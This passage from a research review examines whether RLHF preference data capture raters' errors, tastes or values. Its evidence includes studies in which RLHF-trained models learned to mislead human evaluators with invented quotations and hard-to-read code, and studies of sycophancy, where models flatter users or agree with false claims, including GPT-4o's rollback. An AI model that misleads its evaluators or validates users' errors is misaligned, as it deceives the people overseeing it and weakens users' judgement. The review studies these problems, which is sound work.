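If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, RLHF could train models to sound more confident without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, by comparing it to Command 52B from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Llama 2's answers were more assertive than Command's answers with the same quality score.

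This comparison cannot show that RLHF was responsible. Cohere had also tuned Command on human preference scores, though unlike Meta, it did not repeatedly score the model's own new answers. The two models also differed in size and came from companies with different data. Llama 2 followed the instructions on tone more dramatically, which could account for some of its assertive answers. Without those instructions, it was not always confident. When asked how to make sloe gin, it began by warning that making it might be illegal and that some recipes might be toxic. Hosking and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the test with the same base model.

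Zhou and colleagues came closer to that test by comparing successive versions of GPT-3. The base version and the one OpenAI tuned only on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF did the opposite.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people became worse at judging a model's answers after the model was trained with RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

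The time limits applied to these evaluators, not to the people whose judgments trained the models. One reading model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another on verdicts given without a time limit. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate how their students checked code. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved.

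| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators of the first reading model ended up less accurate than if they had guessed, which would have been right half the time with two options. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Tone was only part of what misled them. The trained models also invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and they stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an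 argument. The programs became harder to read, so students relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which faulty programs often passed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original paper's code and disputed its conclusion about RLHF. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from that excerpt. The reward models received none of the story. Training could therefore reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

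Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-vote version with Llama 3.1, full stories and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It weakens the evidence about raters less, because evaluators who had the whole passage and were paid for accuracy still approved more wrong answers when the arguments were better made.

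Two later studies complicate the idea that confidence wins people over. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test of marketplace advice, unverified claims became more common, but so did weasel words, which avoid commitment. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered quiz takers towards wrong answers more successfully than paid human persuaders did, but it failed more than half the time.

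### Separating the mistake from the taste

The clearest evidence of mistakes comes from Wen and colleagues, because their evaluators lost money by approving wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues' error-checkers and Steyvers and colleagues' participants also had to judge correctness, so their errors count as mistakes even if they came from a liking for firm answers. Ordinary preference data do not show whether raters misjudged an answer's accuracy or simply liked its confidence, and neither do Hosking and colleagues' overall quality scores.

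A side result from Hosking and colleagues suggests that inattention partly explains those scores. The people who checked for errors also gave each answer an overall score, and their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores from people who only rated quality. Some of the people who only rated quality may have cared about the same errors but not looked for them. But the list of errors may also have shown raters what the researchers wanted them to care about.

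Comparing answers side by side may also help raters catch some errors they would miss in a single answer. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people who saw one response at a time trusted it whatever explanation came with it. When they ranked several responses together, they trusted those with explanations more, but false explanations lowered their trust.

An experimenter could find out how much taste remains by telling raters which claims are true and then asking them to choose between firm and hedged versions of the same answer. Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues did this. If raters still chose a firm falsehood over a hedged one, that would be good evidence of taste. A preference for the firm version of a true answer would be harder to classify, because raters could reasonably object that the hedge leads people to check a claim that is already correct.

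## Do raters reward answers that agree with them?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the sun looks yellow from space and asks for a comment. One answer agrees with him, and another explains that the sun looks white from there. A rater who picks the agreeing answer may also believe the sun looks yellow. Or she may know he is wrong and still think an assistant should back up its user. If he had said the sun looks white, she could have picked the agreeing answer because it was correct.

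An answer can agree with the rater's own view, with the view of the user who wrote the prompt, or with the evidence. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when the answer should correct or qualify the user's view. Counting only how often agreeable answers win doesn't distinguish sycophantic answers from correct ones.

In the best-known data, the rater's view is also hard to separate from the user's, because Anthropic's workers and the Arena's visitors rated answers to prompts they had written themselves. An answer that agreed with the user therefore agreed with the rater, unless the rater had typed an opinion she didn't hold.

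Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling an answer sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less reliable, for instance because it leaves a false premise unexamined or omits a needed caveat. Warmth alone doesn't count, and neither does a change of position in response to new evidence. So far they have tried the rule on only 48 items. Anyone applying it must still decide what a reliable answer would have been, which is much harder for a question about a family quarrel than for one about the colour of the sun.

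### Agreement in Anthropic's data

In the study most often cited on this question, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the company's public dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy, writing quality and authoritativeness. Two of the features measured how well a reply agreed with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the human had stated or implied. Each feature scored +1 if GPT-4 picked reply A, −1 if it picked reply B, and 0 if it found them similar.

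Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which works like style control without the model scores. It gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into the probability that reply A wins. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so features that people can name predicted the choices almost as well as the reward model did.

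No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that differed from the other only in matching the user's beliefs would have won at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although authoritativeness was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthful replies also won more often, other things being equal.

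The raters had written the prompts, so this result is about agreement with a user who is also the rater. The regression adjusts for truthfulness, at least as GPT-4 judged it, so raters weren't just choosing true replies that happened to agree with them. However, the feature covers the user's preferences as well as their beliefs. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and picks the reply without meat, that reply matches her preferences but isn't sycophantic. Some of the effect probably comes from warranted agreement of this kind.

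A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues tested unwarranted agreement directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, including the one about the yellow sun, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a reply that argued for the false belief. To make the false reply as persuasive as possible, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and used a reward model to select the best. Five people without internet access judged each pair.

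The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They were not the mistaken user, so they had no stake in being told they were right. Some may have shared the misconception, and others may have found the argument for it convincing. Either would be a mistake about the facts, much like the mistakes people make about confident answers, rather than a preference for agreement.

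The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the false reply higher 95% of the time. A preference for detail could explain much of that 95% figure, because the false reply was a full and carefully selected argument.

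In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest a way to separate the rater's own view from the user's. If raters mainly reward answers that match their own beliefs, the tilt towards agreement should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and weaker when someone else judges them. If raters mainly think an assistant ought to support the user, it should matter much less who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues offer the first explanation as a conjecture and do not test it.

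### Is the agreement warranted?

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examines whether raters favour agreement even when it is inappropriate. It covers Anthropic's public dataset, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783.

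Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, labelled each claim by how well the evidence supports it, with separate labels for matters of faith or value and for personal experiences that nobody else can check. It also rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to the user's claim to 6 for explicit validation.

The main measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

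| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Ties pull the gap towards zero. Without them, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both the Anthropic and the Arena data, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the upper limit of 56% that Sharma and colleagues found by a different method, but unlike theirs, it isn't adjusted for other features of the answers. An answer that validates a true claim also tends to be correct, so even raters who cared only about accuracy would produce a positive gap.

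That makes the results for different kinds of claim more informative:

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

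Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They say this counts against the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The Anthropic and Community Alignment columns mostly fit their conclusion. The Arena column fits it less well, because its largest gap is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where visitors were much more likely to favour the answer that agreed with them.

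The researchers reported only results based on more than 100 comparisons. With a sample near that minimum, the margin of error would be over 10 points either way. The true values behind the −2.3% and +3.4% could easily be zero, but the +23.4% would still be clearly positive.

On the Arena, the gap also grew with the importance of the topic, from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones, but in Anthropic's data it shrank from 12.5% to 2.9%. A general human liking for agreement would not obviously explain both results. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic's workers had instructions and the Arena's visitors did not.

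All of these figures depend on the AI grader. It matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and matched five experts on 93% of another 99. Random errors would mostly shrink the gaps, but a consistent error could create one, for instance if the grader counted a warm tone as agreement. Two other graders gave gaps in the same direction, again with the smallest in Community Alignment, though language models may make the same errors as each other.

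The researchers also have a stake in the result. They did the work at Meta, which trains chat models on preference data, and three of them helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. They suggest that representative groups of annotators may be better at penalising unwarranted validation. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the choice of annotators caused the difference in results.

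Training on raters' preferences could make a model sycophantic even if the raters reward agreement only when it is warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons while the model learns more broadly that agreeing is rewarded.

### Advice that people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how agreement affects people and whether they like it. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

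In the first of two experiments, 804 people each read a conflict of this kind and a randomly assigned AI response that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the community that the poster was wrong. They then answered questions as if they were the poster. In the second, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

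| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

People discussing their own conflicts rated the sycophantic chatbot about half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale, but were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends after using it. Participants also trusted the sycophantic versions more and were more willing to use them again. The effects barely changed when Cheng and colleagues adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

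Because the experiments used random assignment, they are better evidence that agreement itself earns approval than a correlation in preference data would be. In the first experiment, the rater and the user were different people, but participants were asked to take the poster's side when they answered, which may have made them react to praise as the poster would. In the second, the rater was also the user, so an answer that agreed with one agreed with the other.

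It is easier to tell whether the agreement was unwarranted in the imagined conflicts, because a community had already judged them. For the real ones, Cheng and colleagues asked people to recall something similar to those cases, but nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been in the right and had little to apologise for. The study also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, so it can't show whether anyone later regretted following the advice.

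Participants also rated a single response or conversation instead of choosing between two. This could matter because the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person in the conflict significantly less often and included less about that person's point of view. In a pairwise comparison, the rival answer might have shown raters that point of view before they chose, though they might still have preferred the flattering answer.

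### How a small tilt grows

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically how RLHF could turn a modest preference for agreement into a much stronger habit. If the last training stage struck the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting, the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ would become

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

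Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this stage, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty, so β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters choose agreeing answers over corrections 56% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that preference into a reward gap of 0.24. If every agreeing answer has this advantage over every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.24\beta}$. The model would then agree 24% of the time with β at 1, about 46% with β at 5, and about 74% with β at 10, although the raters' preference is the same in all three cases.

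How much training increases agreement depends on the starting model as well as the reward. If the model never agrees with the false claim, training has no agreeing answers to make more common. Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, mild training will make the model correct users more often if a few corrections win by such a wide margin that their high rewards outweigh many narrow losses.

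Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection to the right answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the corrections scored higher on most prompts.

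The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept whichever scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports their account of how optimisation works, but it is weaker evidence about raters, because the researchers did not trace the reward models' preferences back to the human choices behind them.

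Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. For example, as training went on, the model gave more flattering feedback on arguments the user liked and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated that kind of mistake less often.

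The best-known case in a released product is GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. OpenAI also published a post-mortem. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. If so, users' preferences were only part of the cause, because OpenAI had decided how much they should count. But OpenAI's explanation isn't a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how the model would have behaved with a different weighting.

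### Agreement before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that models learn most of their sycophancy before preference training. They tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training follows. Two of the models also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

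The researchers used three tests. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer in maths or medicine when the user objects. The second measures how often a model picks the user's position when he describes his background and opinions and then asks which of two positions it supports. The third measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

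| Test and model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Dropping correct answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Dropping correct answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sharing opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sharing opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
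| Sharing opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Personal advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After instruction tuning, every model scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The increase on personal advice came almost entirely from instruction tuning. On the test of whether models drop correct answers, the base models scored highest, and instruction tuning lowered the scores.

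The 92% figure comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion test, where preference training raised the score from 84.8% to 92.0%. The test offered only two positions, so a model picking at random would agree with the user half the time. Preference training cut the share of answers that went against the user from 15.2% to 8.0%, or by nearly half, which is a larger effect than the 92% figure suggests. OLMo 3's largest rise on the same test, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, after preference training had ended.

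The tests also measure different kinds of agreement. A model is plainly wrong to drop a correct answer under pressure. But it isn't necessarily wrong to share a user's opinion on a disputed question in philosophy, and a person in distress may need to have her feelings acknowledged. Some of the agreement that the philosophy and distress tests measure may therefore be appropriate.

The study gives good reason to doubt that preference training is the only or main source of sycophancy in these models. It doesn't show that human raters in general are free of a bias towards agreement, because none of the tests examines their choices. At the preference stage, developers can also use choices made by another model, which may favor agreement less or more than people's choices do. If the example answers in instruction tuning came from chat models that had already learned from human ratings, the raters'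 preferences could have entered at that earlier stage. Larger commercial models may also behave differently, since their developers can optimize more strongly for reward.

Developers' wording can have a similar effect without human raters. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading guides for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, then trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge that followed the guides. They had picked values likely to encourage agreement, but their request for the guides never mentioned sycophancy. The resulting guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite of each value.

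## Do ratings follow what raters say matters to them?

Someone who cares most about accuracy should favor accurate answers more than someone who mainly wants to be entertained. If people's ratings were unrelated to what they say matters to them, that would suggest the ratings record taste. To test this, researchers need the same people to both say what matters to them and rate answers, but most preference data contain only choices.

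### What PRISM collected

PRISM is the best-known dataset with both ratings and raters' stated priorities. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first used a slider to show how much they agreed that it is important for an AI model to be, for example, factual and informative, safe, or creative and inspiring. Each then had about six conversations with AI models, some on any topic they liked, some on something important to them and some on a controversial subject.

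The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four models from a set of 21 answered it. She rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which Kirk and colleagues stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing her the number. They didn't tell her what makes an answer good. After the conversation, she rated her favourite answer on the attributes in the survey, rated how much each attribute had mattered to her choice, and commented in her own words. Kirk and colleagues told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length wouldn't distort the ratings, but the median answer in the later reanalysis had 57.

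Participants said they cared most about helpfulness, which averaged 89.6 out of 100, and factuality, at 88.7. Whether a model reflects "my values or cultural perspectives" came last, at 54.2, and opinions on it varied widely. Participants could still have used their values to rate answers. Someone who doesn't want a model to echo her politics may still hold it to a standard of accuracy that she would defend.

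### What raised a rating

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who also wrote the French study of replayed answers, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 participants. They measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were proxies for attributes in the survey. For example, they used numbers and capitalised words as proxies for being factual and informative. The other five features, including length and formatting, had no counterpart in the survey.

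A regression compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. These are some of the weights, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature:

| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance (similarity in meaning to the prompt) | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no broken-off or repetitive text) | +1.58 |
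| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight even though PRISM was designed to limit its influence. As on the Arena, some of that weight may come from content, since a 57-word answer can easily omit something the participant needed, and another sentence may supply it. The weight is also small compared with the 52 points between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation.

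The model and screen position together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven features meant to represent the survey raised this to 22.6%. Adding instead the five features the survey didn't cover raised it to 23.1%, and adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%. So the features outside the survey explained at least as much additional variation as those meant to represent it.

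But nearly three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it is probably noise, since the slider had no visible numbers. The rest could come from anything the 12 features don't measure, including whether the facts were right and whether the participant agreed with the answer. The 19.5% isn't evidence that ratings reflect substance either, since models differ in style as well as ability. Anyone who claims that ratings mostly reflect manner would have to show that manner also accounts for the unexplained part.

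### Stated priorities and rewarded answers

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. Almost everyone had called helpfulness important, so they compared each participant's importance rating for an attribute with her average across all seven. They also measured the attributes in three ways, because the result might depend on the measure.

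One measure was the text stand-in. Another was a blend of all 12 features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions of the attribute. The last was based only on the reputation of the model that wrote the text, meaning how strong other participants had perceived that model to be on the attribute. The researchers built the blend and the reputations using data from half the participants and tested them on the other half.

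| Measure of the attribute | Average effect of stated priority | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text stand-in | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Blend of 12 features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Model's reputation among other participants | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The effect is how many more rating points a higher score on the measure added when a participant placed the attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities.

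People who said they put facts first gave no detectable extra credit to answers packed with names and numbers, while participants in general rewarded length, whatever their priorities. The lack of a detectable effect supports the view that the comparisons measure taste, because it is hard to call a stated priority a standard someone applies across cases if it makes no difference to what she rewards.

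However, most of the stand-ins were poor measures. For example, the density of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer, so they may have rewarded factual answers without rewarding that density. Two did better. Coherence tracked how well written participants found an answer, and phrases such as "some people argue" tracked how many viewpoints they thought it covered. Participants' stated priorities had no detectable effect on the weight of either stand-in, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

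The average effect of 0.85 counts against the strong form of the taste reading, which holds that people's stated priorities play no part in their ratings. For example, participants who gave safety a high priority tended to favour models that other people had found safe. A general liking for good models doesn't explain this. When Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the models' reputation for a different attribute, the average effect fell to −0.06. When they removed each model's overall reputation and kept only its particular strengths, an effect of 0.29 remained.

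The evidence for standards is still limited. Models with a good reputation for one attribute usually had a good reputation for the others, and participants judged the attributes only for the answer they liked best. The effect also varied between attributes. It was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for good writing, but only 0.17 (standard error 0.29) for reflecting the participant's values. The measure is weakest for values, because a model that seems to share other people's values may not share the participant's.

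More importantly, a model can have a reputation for accuracy without being accurate. A participant may sincerely want correct answers and still favour a model that only sounds correct. The 0.85 is evidence that people apply their stated priorities to answers as they perceive them, but an answer's manner could still shape how they perceive it.

### What raters know about their own choices

The manner of an answer was associated with how participants perceived it. Participants found longer answers more factual and informative, and thought they covered more viewpoints. They found answers with lists and headings more helpful. These associations are weak, and some of the perceptions may be accurate, since the survey combined "factual" and "informative" in one item and longer answers usually are more informative.

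The reasons participants gave for their choices followed the same perceptions. When participants found an answer more creative than usual, they also tended to say creativity had mattered more to their choice. Measured differences in length and formatting were only weakly associated with the reasons. Participants gave their reasons and perceptions together, after the conversation, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

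The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments and often report a plausible theory instead. The PRISM results fit a milder version of this claim. A participant may know that she wants an informative answer without knowing that length helped convince her she had found one. Her vote would then rest on a value, with length as a sometimes unreliable clue to informativeness, and perhaps not on any liking for length itself.

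People showed more self-knowledge when they commented on something concrete, such as length. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and found that 24% of participants had asked for longer answers and 7% for shorter ones. Those who asked for longer answers gave length more weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for shorter answers gave it less. On average, participants added 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length. The regression estimates that someone who had asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations would add about 1.2 fewer. The link also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just describing a choice they had already made.

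An independent coder's check found that the search rules missed roughly four in five such requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Oddly, a request had no detectable link with the weight on length in the conversation that prompted it. Still, a plain request was linked to the weight on length, while participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes had no detectable link with it. A person who says she wants brevity seems to be reporting a real preference of her own, which is a good candidate for taste in the strict sense.

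Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. If those differences follow a bell curve, the estimated spread implies that about one participant in 11 prefers shorter answers. How much the same person rewarded length varied about as much between conversations as it did between participants, so a stable preference explains only part of any single rating.

A model that treated all participants alike put two answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding the priorities participants stated on survey sliders did not detectably improve it. Adding their comments about concrete features raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, tied for the largest gain from any personal information, while a better model of participants in general added 1.11 points. These figures come from short histories of short answers by 2023 models, and six conversations are too few to estimate one person's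 preferences well.

### Manner and content in other datasets

Chen and colleagues chose their 12 features in advance, so they could only find reasons for liking an answer that they had thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, learned the features from the data instead. They turned each of the two answers in a comparison into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe these differences with 32 features, using about four for any one pair.

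A language model then examined pairs where a feature was strong and described the difference, for example as "uses emojis". Another model checked that the description fitted pairs that hadn't been used to write it. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Across the five datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed most closely, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena and 77% for PRISM, but only 30% for Anthropic's public set, where the features don't capture most of what the reward model learned.

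Movva and colleagues do not sort their features into manner and content, but many fall fairly clearly on one side. Some of the stronger effects, in percentage points of win rate, are:

| Dataset | Manner | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type: +19 | Refusing the request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists: −48 | Concrete, practical suggestions: +36 |
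| Anthropic | Neutral tone without profanity: +14 | Helping with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone: +9 | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply: +44 |

Most of the features concern content, but layout has some of the largest effects. In Community Alignment, only two of the 31 features describe layout, and they have the largest and third-largest effects in the dataset. On the Arena, layout also has more opportunities than refusals to affect ratings, since the two answers differed in formatting in 45% of pairs and in whether they refused in only 16%.

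These figures can't be added up to give the share of votes decided by manner, because the features overlap and some mix manner with substance, as when an answer avoids stating an opinion. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so their results leave out many of the votes in which accuracy would have mattered most.

The mix also depends on which answers raters had to choose between. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its answers from many models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, so the differences were mostly in what the answers recommended. A rater who cares about tradition or social justice cannot show it by choosing between two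 answers that treat the subject alike. Some choices that seem to show a concern with style or tone may have been made that way because the answers differed in little else.

However, a preference about content doesn't always reveal a value. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, probably because they were irrelevant and not because the annotators opposed environmentalism. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found answers that brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. For example, when a user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event, the answer recommended renting or thrift shopping to be eco-friendly.

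Arena visitors often chose an answer that supplied sexual or harmful material over one that refused, and Movva and colleagues call such votes misaligned. When they reversed the recorded winner in 1,000 of these comparisons, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The model had clearly learned something about content from the original votes. But a developer's disagreement with a vote is no evidence that the voter was expressing a taste. A visitor who thinks adults should be free to read explicit fiction might defend his vote with reasons, and apply the same principle to other people's requests.

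How much a dataset seems to reflect values can also depend on how researchers describe it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents an earlier method, in which a language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that would explain them. Movva and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, report that it tended to produce general principles, such as answering the user's question directly with specifics, and that it missed the Arena's preference for formatting. Such a principle sounds like a standard people would endorse, but a rater who seems to follow it may have been responding partly to bullet points.

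Annotators often mention such details. Some in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the features that the method picked out for that comparison, against 33.3% for features chosen at random. One annotator said she preferred an answer because its list format made a route easier to follow. A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned a feature, and a mention doesn't show that the feature decided the choice. Still, the annotator who preferred the list knew that the layout had influenced her and gave a reason for liking it.

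## What would make a preference a value?

The annotator who liked a list because it made a route easier to follow could give a reason for her vote. Under this report's working definition, a value is a standard that a person can give reasons for, applies across cases and would stand by on reflection. These conditions come from older debates in philosophy and economics, and a preference can meet one of them and fail another.

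### From wanting to valuing

In *Against Parsimony* (1984), the economist Albert Hirschman described a taste as, almost by definition, a preference that nobody argues about. Once a person argues about it, with others or with herself, it has become a value. Hirschman was criticising the habit of treating people's tastes as fixed and explaining changes in their behaviour by prices and incomes. People also have preferences about their own preferences, which he called metapreferences. A smoker, for example, may wish he didn't want cigarettes, and the wish may eventually change what he buys. *Shifting Values*, a later commentary, adds that for Hirschman a change in tastes counts as a change in values if a metapreference came first.

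By this test, the annotator's preference for lists counts as a value if she defends it to someone who prefers paragraphs. The test is easy to pass, because people also argue about matters of taste, such as pizza toppings.

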